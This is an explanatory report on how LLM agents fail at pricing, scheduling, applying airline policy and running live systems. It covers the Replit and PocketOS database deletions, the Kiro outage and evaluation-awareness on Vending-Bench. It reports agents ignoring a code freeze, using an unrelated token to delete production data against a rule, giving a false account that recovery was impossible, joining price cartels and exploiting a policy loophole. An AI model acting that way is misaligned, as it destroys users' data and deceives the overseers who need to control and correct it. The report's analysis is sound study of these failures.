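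If the checkout software had refused any price below an item's cost, Claudius could not have sold tungsten cubes at a loss, no matter what customers told it. That price floor would not have stopped the refunds and store credits of the second phase, so a shop also needs a limit on what the agent can give away after a sale. A price ceiling does little against the "resetting" rules of some repricing tools. It would probably also fail to prevent GPT-5.2's average price of 1.79, which was only 22% above the competitive level.

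### Few sellers and simple buyers

Fish and colleagues ran their pricing experiments with two sellers and customers who follow a formula, and they concede that this market leaves out many real-world complexities. Prices stayed above the competitive level when they added random changes in demand, products of unequal quality or agents with different instructions, but none of these variations added a third seller. The petrol study had real customers, but its clearest results also came from small local markets. The findings therefore apply best where few sellers compete, as on many airline routes, and much less to a product with 50 sellers.

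How simulated buyers react to prices also affects whether a price floor holds. In the Arena, a one-cent difference apparently wiped out a competitor's water sales. In Fish and colleagues' simulated market, a firm that undercuts by 0.01 sells only about 4% more than its competitor. Tourists on a San Francisco street probably behave more like the buyers in Fish's market, which would make a price floor easier to sustain than it was in July.

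Simulations may also understate the problem. Fish and colleagues point out that they let their agents communicate only through prices, while the Arena's agents used email to arrange cartels. Firms including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu are already beginning to use such tools. Fish and colleagues also cite research finding that markups grew faster at companies that adopted any kind of AI pricing. That is only a correlation, since companies with growing markups may be more likely to invest in such software.

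Simulated buyers that follow a formula can't haggle, whereas customers in Project Vend haggled prices down below cost. An agent that overcharges in a simulation might therefore undercharge in a shop where customers can talk to it. Buyers who see only a posted price, as at a petrol station, can't haggle it down.

Finally, an agent may recognize that it is in a simulation. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on Vending-Bench 2 in November 2026. The model recalled details from the benchmark's paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were part of the test. It also missed wholesale prices because it placed only small orders. If Opus 5.5 had similar suspicions in the Arena, its refusals to collude would be weaker evidence of what it would do in a real market. Likewise, Opus 5 may have joined cartels more readily than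 it otherwise would if it treated the simulation as a game.

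## LLM agents that schedule, dispatch and apply written rules

A shop can survive a few bad prices, but a single broken rule can make a whole crew roster unusable. An LLM can help to produce such a plan in at least three ways. Suppose a manager at the invented airline with three crews asks one to cover tomorrow's flights:

- It can write the roster itself.
- It can translate the request into an optimization problem and let a conventional solver compute the roster.
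- It can supervise the airline's usual optimizer and step in when that fails, for example by calling in a reserve crew and running the optimizer again.

An LLM that writes the roster itself may make arithmetic errors. An LLM that translates the scheduling problem for a solver may misstate it, and the solver will then return a correct answer to the wrong problem. An LLM that repairs a failed plan may fix one fault and cause another.

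### Charging cars with and without a solver

The electric-car test by Rojas and colleagues compares having an LLM write a charging plan with having it translate a request for a solver. The test uses charging records from Caltech, and a plan must stay within the site's 50-kilowatt limit and charge each car only while it is parked there. The solver's objective includes a penalty of $1 million for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) it fails to deliver, so it always puts delivery ahead of cost.

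| | Energy not delivered | Sessions fully served | Peak load | Electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, alone or called by either LLM | 27.82 kWh | 71% | 47 kW | $100.83 |
| GPT-4o alone | 209 kWh | 36% | 77 kW | $95.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 265 kWh | 28% | 28 kW | $62.84 |

These figures are averages, and even the solver leaves some demand unmet because on busy days the site limit makes it impossible to charge every car in time. The unaided LLMs seem cheaper only because they delivered less electricity. A manager who looked only at the bill would choose Sonnet's schedules, which cost 38% less than the best feasible ones. Rojas and colleagues write that both LLMs broke the site limit, but Sonnet's peak averaged only 28 kW, so its main fault must have been charging too little.

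With access to the solver, both LLMs matched its result on all 20 days and never made a faulty call. The solver did all the arithmetic, so the LLMs only had to read the times and amounts correctly, and a request such as "EV1 arrives 6pm leaves 10pm needs 20kWh" is hard to misread. The agent took about 30 seconds to schedule each day, while the solver alone took less than a second.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models also did badly at a related task without a solver. Rojas and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to calculate how much power flows through each line of standard test grids, with 40 random variations of each grid. On the largest grid, which has 118 nodes, the average error per line ranged from 54 to 99 megawatts. Agents that called a solver had errors below 0.003 megawatts. Few companies would now use an LLM without tools for such work, since current agents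 can write and run their own solver programs. It is less clear whether they give the solver the right problem.

### OR-License: the work of a consultant

Customers rarely list all their requirements as neatly as in the charging test. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 31 tasks taken from paid consulting projects in operations research, the mathematics of planning. The tasks include scheduling food production, blending coal, grouping warehouse orders and moving shared bikes between stations. None appears to be a crew roster. The original projects were worth $3.68 million in total and took about two experts 4.7 months on average.

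Each agent received the client's original data and a short brief. It could question a simulated client, which answered questions about the business but gave no mathematical advice and revealed at most three new facts per question. The agent then wrote a program to produce the plan. A hidden checker tested the result on every official case, and the task scored zero if the plan broke a constraint in any of them. Valid plans were scored on quality relative to the expert solution the client had accepted, which was set at 100.

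Wang and colleagues ran each of 11 models five times on every task, using Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model edit files and run programs. They repeated the test for three of the models with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Software | Valid plans | Quality of valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 92.9% | 100.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | Claude Code | 88.4% | 97.9 |
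| GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Code | 84.5% | 100.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Code | 78.7% | 99.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 77.4% | 100.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 62.6% | 101.0 |
| Hy3 | Claude Code | 45.2% | 96.9 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 36.8% | 93.6 |

When an agent's plan was valid, it was usually about as good as the expert's. The models differed mainly in how often their plans met the constraints. Results also depended heavily on the surrounding software. Codex helped GPT-5.6 Sol but cut GLM-5.3-Flash's success rate by more than a third.

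The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair to the agents. The expert solution scores 100 by definition because the checker uses it as the reference, and nobody measured how often a second consultant given the same brief would break a constraint. The test also leaves out the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra. The agents were cheap, at an average of $0.49 to $49 per attempt, but the original projects presumably included work that the test doesn't cover.

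Specialists then traced the errors in a set of runs to the point where each began. Claude Opus 5 failed in 22.6% of its attempts, and 42.7% of its errors were misstatements of static constraints, which are limits such as a machine's capacity. For Grok 4.6, 69% of the errors concerned the objective or the treatment of uncertainty. Faults in programming and delivery were the largest category only for GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3, where they made up a third of the errors.

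Some of these errors seem to be systematic. The published variation between Opus 5's five runs implies that it had mixed results on only three tasks and failed five or six others every time. Qwen3.8-Max had nearly the same success rate, but its results were mixed on about half the tasks. A company could catch many of Qwen's errors by running it several times and comparing the plans, but this would miss an error that Opus 5 repeats in every run.

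Asking the client more questions might help. Depending on the model, agents asked 87% to 98% of their questions before they had written any solver code. Those early questions led to a confirmed solution of a problem at most 37% of the time. One model reached 71% with questions about a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks. But late questions were rare, and an agent that asks one usually has a specific problem in mind, so this doesn't prove that asking later is better in general.

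### How a program can run perfectly and solve the wrong problem

A solver can check a plan only against the constraints in its model. Suppose an airline's rule reads: "Crews get a 48-hour rest every week, and no more than seven days may pass between the end of one such rest and the start of the next." An agent translates this as "each week from Monday to Sunday must contain an unbroken 48-hour rest". That sounds like the same rule, but it treats these two-week rosters differently:

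| Rest in week 1 | Rest in week 2 | Days between rests | Written rule | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday and Tuesday | 5 | legal | legal |
| Monday and Tuesday | Saturday and Sunday | 10 | illegal | legal |
| Sunday and the next Monday | Sunday and the next Monday | 5 | legal | illegal |

In the middle row, a crew can work ten consecutive days. The program runs without an error message, the solver reports an optimal roster, and the roster passes a check that counts rests per calendar week. In the last row, the agent's version rejects a legal roster because each rest is split between two weeks.

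The solver will choose the illegal roster when doing so saves money, for instance when a busy holiday period covers exactly those ten days. To stay legal, the airline would have to rest the crew for two of those days and call in a replacement at the earlier price of €1,000 a day, so the illegal roster looks €2,000 cheaper.

The same holds whenever an agent leaves out a rule altogether. If L is the set of legal plans and M is the larger set that the solver searches without the rule, then:

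> lowest cost in M ≤ lowest cost in L

Leaving out a constraint never makes the best plan look worse and often makes it look better, so an unexpectedly good result is a reason to check the model for missing constraints.

One task in *ORAgentBench*, a test of 107 planning tasks by Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), required a network of 3D printers to deliver at least a minimum share of every order. GPT-5.4 misread this rule and let its program reject orders. The resulting plan skipped three of the 20 orders, and its reported profit of 12,306 was 5% higher than the 11,688 that DeepSeek V4 Pro earned with a valid plan. GPT-5.4 had also written a checker, but it contained the same misreading and approved the plan.

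In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 scheduled operations for a hospital that owned a single robotic scope. It limited how often surgeons could use the scope each day, but not how many could use it at once. The solver reported an optimal schedule in which two operations in different rooms needed the scope at the same minute. In a third, GPT-5.4's plan passed 516 of the agent's own checks but exceeded the limit on chicken production for Tuesday. The reported result was also better than any valid plan could achieve, so anyone who knew the upper bound could have seen that something was wrong.

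The best agent, GPT-5.4, passed only 35.5% of the tasks, and faults in the mathematical model accounted for 54.8% of all failures. Li and colleagues used models from spring 2026 or earlier, so that pass rate is weak evidence about current ones. It also isn't comparable with the rates in *OR-License*, because here an agent could fail by producing a valid but low-quality plan. But newer models still misread constraints, as the later results for Opus 5 show.

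Having the same agent run more checks is a weak remedy, for much the same reason that California's physical check failed to stop the exports in 2020. A better remedy is to have someone who knows the rule write a few test plans before looking at the agent's model. The three rosters in the table would expose the mistranslated rest rule. If the text allows two readings, as India's rule on consecutive night duties does, someone has to ask the regulator.

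Expert instructions did not reliably solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 guides written by specialists, it produced valid plans for 35% of the hard tasks, up from 24% without the guides. But across all the tasks, it failed 12 that it had passed without the guides and newly passed only eight. The run with 516 passed checks was one of those 12 failures.

### Applying an airline's written policy

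Customer-service agents apply written rules directly, usually without a solver. The best-known test is tau-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its airline tasks, an agent with booking tools and a written policy talks to a simulated customer, and the test compares the final bookings with the expected ones. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, solved fewer than half of the tasks in the original study, but later models have done better.

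A successor, tau2-bench, produced an unusual failure. In one task, a customer wants to change the flights on a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids such changes, so the expected answer is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 instead proposed upgrading to a higher cabin first and then changing the flights on the upgraded ticket. The test counted this as a failure, although the policy permitted each step, as Anthropic pointed out when it released the model in November 2025.

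The policy restricted single actions but not sequences of actions. Suppose a basic ticket costs €100, a flexible one costs €180 and an upgrade from basic to flexible costs €50. Customers can buy the basic ticket and upgrade only if their plans change, for a total of €150. If their plans don't change, they pay €100 and save €80. An experienced human agent might know this trick too, but a company that uses one LLM for all its customers could suddenly see it in thousands of bookings.

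Whether the agent did anything wrong depends on the purpose of the rule. If the airline only wants customers to pay extra for flexibility, the upgrade works reasonably well. If it wants basic tickets never to change, it has to state that the restriction still applies after an upgrade. An optimizer would exploit the same gap if its constraints covered each step separately. Unlike an optimizer, an LLM can read the policy's stated purpose, if there is one, and ask about the doubtful case.

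The episode also makes high scores on such tests harder to interpret. A weak model may pass this task because it misses the second route that causes a stronger model to fail. Someone has to read the failed conversations to determine whether the model broke a rule or the answer key was incomplete.

### Replanning after a disruption

Few tests cover the situation that overwhelmed Southwest, in which events disrupt a plan already under way. No published test seems to have LLM agents reassign airline crews after a disruption. The closest tests involve holiday trips, factories, railways and power grids. The agents in those tests also start with a correct account of what has gone wrong, whereas Southwest's schedulers worked from outdated records.

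Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, tested three methods on 500 trips in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. In 125 cases no solution existed, and the correct answer was to say so. In the first row of the table, an LLM extracts the requirements for a solver, which then plans the whole trip again. Both rows that involve an LLM use Gemini 3.8 Flash.

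| Method | Correct outcomes | Original plan kept | Changes per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM and solver plan again from scratch | 97.0% | 65% | 6.6 |
| Conventional repair program without an LLM | 96.8% | 93% | 1.0 |
| LLM edits the existing plan | 87.8% | 93% | 1.0 |

The first two methods differ by a single case out of 500, but planning from scratch changed far more of the trip than necessary. This could be a serious drawback for an airline. If the same ratio held for crews, 100 disruptions an hour would require 660 changes instead of 100, and the schedulers in the earlier queue example could process only 300. Adding a penalty for each change would probably be a simple fix, because the solver had no instruction to stay close to the old plan.

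The choice of LLM mattered most in the cases without a solution. The method that plans from scratch recognized only 85 of these 125 cases with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the editing method recognized 60 with Qwen 3.8 Flash. An airline needs to know quickly that no legal crew exists so it can cancel the flight early enough to warn passengers.

Evidence from factories is older. *ALAS* (2025) simulated 20 random machine failures to test an LLM-based planner. *DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) had ten LLMs choose the next job in 70 simulated workshops while machines broke down and new orders arrived. The LLMs finished between 1.0% and 1.9% later than the best schedule found for each workshop. The best of 24 fixed rules finished 1.1% later, the median rule 1.9% and the worst 52%. The LLMs therefore did about as well as a well-chosen rule, so they are useful mainly to a factory that doesn't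 know which rule to choose. The models were small or dated from 2025, so stronger ones may do better.

Cao and colleagues also report that giving the LLM too much information harmed its performance. The average delay was 0.65% when the LLM saw summary statistics and 1.66% when it also saw the full structure of the problem. But the standard error of the second figure is about one percentage point, so the difference may be due to chance.

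*ORAgentBench* includes eight tasks in which new events arrive after the agent has submitted a plan. Some earlier decisions are frozen, and one invalid revision fails the whole task. At least one of the 14 combinations of model and software passed five of the eight. Across all 107 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 47 at least once in three runs but only 14 in all three. This inconsistency matters to users such as an airline in the middle of a storm, which may have time for only one attempt.

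Rojas and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent that supervises power grids and fixes problems in them. It handled 39 scenarios on three small test grids, mostly faults such as a lost or overloaded line. The agent proposed a change, simulated the grid, looked for remaining violations and tried again. It removed every violation in 17 scenarios and cut the total number of violations from 497 to 237. An LLM that could make only one change, without a simulator, fixed three scenarios. Much of the agent's advantage may therefore come from having more attempts.

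The agent's success rate fell as the grid grew, from eight of 13 scenarios with 14 nodes to six with 30 nodes and three with 57. The larger grids needed more steps than the agent was allowed. The definition of success is also generous, because it requires only that no violations remain. The agent could cut customers' demand, so a repair could count as complete even if it left some customers without power.

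## LLM agents in live operations: deletions, outages and silent errors

Companies let agents work on live systems as well as in simulations, and some agents have deleted real data. The best-documented cases come from software development, where agents write programs and manage databases, rather than from crew rosters or power markets. These cases can still be compared with the older failures by asking whether the agent was wrong about the state of the system, whether anything besides a written instruction limited what it could do, and whether people could see and undo what it did.

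### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent nine days building an app by describing what he wanted to Replit's coding agent, which wrote and ran the code. According to SaaStr, his instructions to stop making changes included eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent carried on. When some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

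The app used one database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realized, and the agent had full access to it. His freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says nobody could have enforced it within Replit's system at the time.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr calls the agent's claim a lie and accuses it of trying to conceal the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more ordinary explanation, that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. An agent without the right documentation can give a confident wrong answer without trying to hide anything. Masad did not dispute the deletion and called it unacceptable.

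Replit responded by separating test data from live data. According to its current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and sees it only through a read-only copy. But if the agent removes a column from the test database, the live database also loses that column when the user publishes the app. Replit flags such changes and waits for approval, so protection against them depends on whether the user reads the warning.

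### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published while the data was still missing. By his account, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, and it was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command. In nine seconds, this deleted the volume, which also held the live database and its backups.

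Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. He complained that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens, but Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed and that Crane's token had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious.

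When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A wrong guess of this kind would fit the events, but it may not be the real cause. The agent also quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user has not requested. Git tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, the interface other software uses to send Railway commands. The deletion therefore violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes a ban on destructive commands in general, and PocketOS's own project rules may have included one.

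The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the remaining data. It eventually recovered everything. Abdelwahab says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

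Lemkin and Crane could both see within minutes or hours that their data was gone, but then got wrong information about whether they could recover it, Lemkin from the agent and Crane from an ordinary dashboard. Crane's customers did a day of emergency work partly because nobody knew that good copies existed.

Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person made them on its website. Deletion commands sent by software took effect immediately, because the company had designed that route for scripts written by people who knew what they wanted. Railway now delays both by 48 hours.

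### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In the third case, the company and the press disagree about what caused the failure. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. Kiro deleted the environment to rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the report, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers did not need a colleague's approval.

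Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. It also said no customer asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since required a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

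The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, but in its published statement it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The dispute over a second incident is similar. Amazon calls the claim that the incident affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder reports the company as saying that it did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so it may still have affected an internal one.

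Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. That is true, but an agent can still raise the risk by making more changes. Suppose one change in 50,000 is a destructive mistake that only tighter permissions could stop. An engineer who makes 20 changes a day, or 5,000 a year, will make such a mistake about once a decade. An agent that makes 400 changes a day with the same error rate will make two a year. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no rates, and this effect wouldn't show up in a rate per change.

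### Instructions, permissions and undo

Permissions limit an agent even when its model fails to apply an instruction, as it may in situations the instruction's author didn't foresee. If PocketOS's token had covered only web addresses, Railway would have rejected the command to delete the volume. Crane draws the same conclusion and calls system prompts (the standing instructions a software maker gives a model) "advisory, not enforcing".

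A limit on an agent's permissions can fail if the agent's own software enforces it. Crane cites an earlier case in which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in its planning mode, which is supposed to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. A limit enforced by the hosting company would still have applied, much as Amazon's own price limits could protect a seller whose pricing tool had failed.

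An agent that isn't allowed to change the live system can't repair it when it fails overnight. Permissions are usually broader or narrower than the task requires. At the invented airline with three crews, permission to change rosters would let an agent do its job but also cancel every flight. A better permission would let it propose any change but publish at most one cancellation a day without approval.

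The ability to undo an action is less useful for schedules than for data. A deleted database can sit unchanged for 48 hours, which gives somebody time to notice the mistake, but after a flight is cancelled, the passengers go home and the crew's duty hours run out. An airline that lets an agent change its schedule therefore needs approval before the change more than a way to reverse it.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

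Two months before the Kiro incident, AWS had a far larger outage that involved no LLM. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to conventional automation in northern Virginia. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory that returns the addresses of working machines.

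AWS automated the upkeep of these addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the work continues if one copy fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. The sequence below follows AWS's account, with invented plan numbers.

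| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | | 99 |
| Waits and retries | Applies plan 140 | 140 |
| Applies plan 100 without checking again | Begins to delete very old plans | 100 |
| | Deletes plan 100 | None |

The directory now returned no addresses for DynamoDB in that region. The missing plan also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a newer plan, and engineers had to repair it by hand. Both programs had done what their designers intended, but the slow one relied on a check that had since gone out of date, which is the same fault as planning from a stale crew record. Repeating the check just before writing would have prevented the failure, as would a rule that the list of addresses may never be empty.

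The directory was working again by 2:25 am, less than three hours after it failed, but the outage lasted until 2:20 pm. AWS's management software has to check in with every physical server every few minutes, and servers that miss the check can't start new virtual machines. Many check-ins had lapsed while DynamoDB was down. When it returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the description of a metastable failure. The engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the machines, which emptied the queues.

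A backlog of network settings also left new machines without a working connection when they started, a problem that lasted until 10:36 am. Automatic health checks tested some of these machines too early, marked them as faulty, removed them from service and then put them back. The checks also removed healthy capacity until engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 am. AWS later disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, and promised to test the recovery process as well as normal operation.

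An LLM agent would be more exposed to the original fault in one respect, because it often takes longer between reading and acting. If other people and programs change a record at random, λ times a minute on average, then:

> chance that a reading is still correct after t minutes = e^(−λt)

Suppose a record changes every ten minutes on average. A program that acts one second after reading it will be acting on current data 99.8% of the time. An agent that spends five minutes considering its options after reading the record will be acting on current data only 61% of the time, unless it rereads the record before acting.

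Agents can also lose their own records. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit. Companies usually run such systems in containers, packages of software that the hosting platform may stop and replace at any time. Of the 265 systems that need to remember something between requests, 37.4% would lose it if they restarted and 41.5% if the platform replaced the container. When the researchers triggered such events in 12 systems, 14 of the 16 failures they had predicted occurred.

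Even when the record is saved, LangGraph may resume an interrupted task by repeating steps the agent had already completed, such as sending an email or charging a payment. An agent that restarted while calling in a reserve crew might call in a second one. The study covers public code for one toolkit, so it measures how many systems are vulnerable, not how often their users have lost anything.

### Silent errors in one agent system

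People noticed the deletions and outages quickly, but *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines failures that nobody noticed at first. They occurred in Wu's personal AI assistant, which runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers and sends Wu messages and daily digests. The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal, and traced each one from its trigger to the moment somebody noticed it.

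| Type | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the environment | 1 | Code that worked on the test computer failed on the live one |
| Wrong assumption in the design | 4 | A program searched three places for a file that was in a fourth |
| Swallowed error | 5 | A used-up quota reached the owner only as "Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | An error message became an industry analysis |
| Missed step in operation | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

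In the industry analysis case, a malformed character in web text broke a request to a model, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote the error message into the channel that the next step read as data. That step asked an LLM to find connections between the day's topics. The model found several error messages and wrote a confident report on a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The owner received the report in a routine digest. Sending diagnostic messages to a separate channel was enough to fix the problem.

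Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". A solver that receives an error message instead of a number will normally stop, whereas an LLM can turn the message into fluent text. If an airline's agent requested the list of rested crews and received an error page, its summary for the morning shift might still read normally. Wu considers this type of failure specific to LLM systems, but one of the four examples doesn't quite fit. In it, the call to the LLM failed, and an ordinary script assembled leftover headings into what looked like a weekly review and recorded that a model had written it.

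In another incident, the agent saved a note about a finished task in a file that the surrounding software reserved for control signals. For the next 13 hours, the software removed all the content from every reply to the owner. Wu then used a permission setting, rather than an instruction, to stop the agent from writing to such files. But permissions can also cause silent failures. In the longest incident, a backup failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access to a disk. The operating system also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that Wu's system recorded as normal.

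People discovered about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. The tests did badly partly because any error they caught would not have counted as silent. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that new checks would at least partly block 13 from happening again. Another 67 checks had run no code for months and therefore always passed. Wu discovered this only by deliberately breaking something to test a new check. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, so a 48-hour delay on deletions would have been too short for some of them.

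The study covers one system with one owner over eight weeks, so its percentages can't be applied to other systems. An unusually attentive owner may explain the 70%. Wu and Claude, the model that helped build the system, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. Failures that nobody had found by June are missing. The individual chains of events are more useful than the totals because Wu has published the full reports and others can check them.

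### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures disrupted email, banking and air traffic in the United States, and some people blamed AI. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) and Newsday's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) report the operators' explanations.

| Operator | What failed | Explanation by 18 November |
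|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, for almost 24 hours | Preliminary: a defect in software first installed in July, exposed when traffic shifted |
| FAA | Air traffic communications | Under investigation: possibly a router that a contractor was installing |
| United Airlines | Internal systems | A technical fault, not a cyberattack |
| JPMorgan Chase | Some transactions | A software bug in the bank's own hardware |
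| Workday | Consistency of customers' data | A problem in its disaster-recovery system |

A fault at United cut pilots off from the data they need for take-off calculations, according to IBTimes UK's *United Airlines Outage Disrupts Departing Flights* (2026). The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights on 13 November but said its own failure had not caused all of them.

The claim about AI comes largely from a television interview with the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin. Vasile (2026) reports in *Mullin* that the secretary passed on a theory from an unnamed person in the technology industry, who believed that AI works too fast for older programs and that its ripple effects had overwhelmed them. Mullin offered no evidence and did not connect the theory to any particular fault. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had "zero evidence" that the events were connected.

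On the evidence so far, these outages were conventional failures. Rubio's statement and the companies' denials mostly concern whether the outages were linked to deliberate attacks. They don't rule out that an AI tool wrote some of the faulty code, but Newsday found no indication that AI was involved in any of the incidents. Senator Mark Warner suggested that AI tools could contribute indirectly, by finding so many security flaws that companies have to change their systems too quickly. That is plausible in general, since researchers had disclosed an unusual number of flaws in October. But none of the explanations in the table mentions a security fix, and Microsoft had installed its defective software three months before those disclosures.

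### American Airlines' rebooking system

In the reports about American Airlines, the software apparently worked as intended. *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking* (Gatemand, 2026) describes AURA, which has rebooked passengers after delays and cancellations since 2023, and a 2025 companion system for passengers who may miss a connection. Gatemand reports that the system moved two passengers, Marc Thiessen and Beverly Hallberg, to later flights without asking, and that it moves people who could still have reached the gate. American replied only that AURA proactively rebooks customers affected by disruptions.

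The article is weak evidence because it is credited to an AI bot and does not establish that AURA uses an LLM. It also reports that passengers had no way to get their original flights back because gate staff could not reverse the changes, yet Hallberg got hers back with a phone call.

Even a system with accurate data would move some passengers who could have made their flight. Suppose a missed connection costs a passenger six hours, because the next flights fill up, while an early move to a later flight costs two. If p is the chance of making the connection, moving the passenger saves time on average when:

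> 6 × (1 − p) > 2, or p < 2/3

If 100 passengers each had a 60% chance of reaching the gate, the system would move all of them, although 60 would have made it. Those 60 lose two hours each and the other 40 save four hours each, so the group saves 40 hours. The 60 still have good reason to complain. The airline could avoid most of their losses by reserving each passenger a seat on the later flight and keeping the original seat open until the doors close, but it then couldn't sell some of those seats to anyone else.

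## Why accident researchers expect such failures to repeat, and whether LLM agents change that

Researchers who study industrial accidents would have found little surprising in the failures at Southwest or AWS. Since the 1980s they have argued that automated and closely linked systems fail in recurring ways. Their explanations concern people, organizations and the connections between machines, so they should apply to many kinds of software. But the main theories predate LLM agents, and some have strong critics.

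### The hardest cases and the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined process plants and aircraft cockpits, where software handles normal operation and people take over when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes the hardest cases.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also need time to learn what state the process is in. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes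 over suddenly must act on very little information.

As software improves, the people who step in when it fails get less practice. Suppose a scheduler repairs 20 crew rosters a day. If software handles 95% of the repairs, the scheduler still does one a day. If it handles 99.9%, the scheduler does one every 50 working days, and it is a case the software could not solve. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. At Southwest, the crew optimizer planned future flights and left broken assignments to schedulers, who presumably had few to fix on most days.

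Supervising the software is difficult too. Even motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, so an alarm has to do the monitoring, and somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the software because it decides faster and better than people, a supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

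Bainbridge suggests regular hands-on control or practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should cover general strategies. Where people must check the details of the software's decisions, it should use methods and a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. About three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. It also found a new one in cloud computing, where systems can become less dependable if developers use cheap resources to bypass company procedures.

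### Accidents that nobody designed

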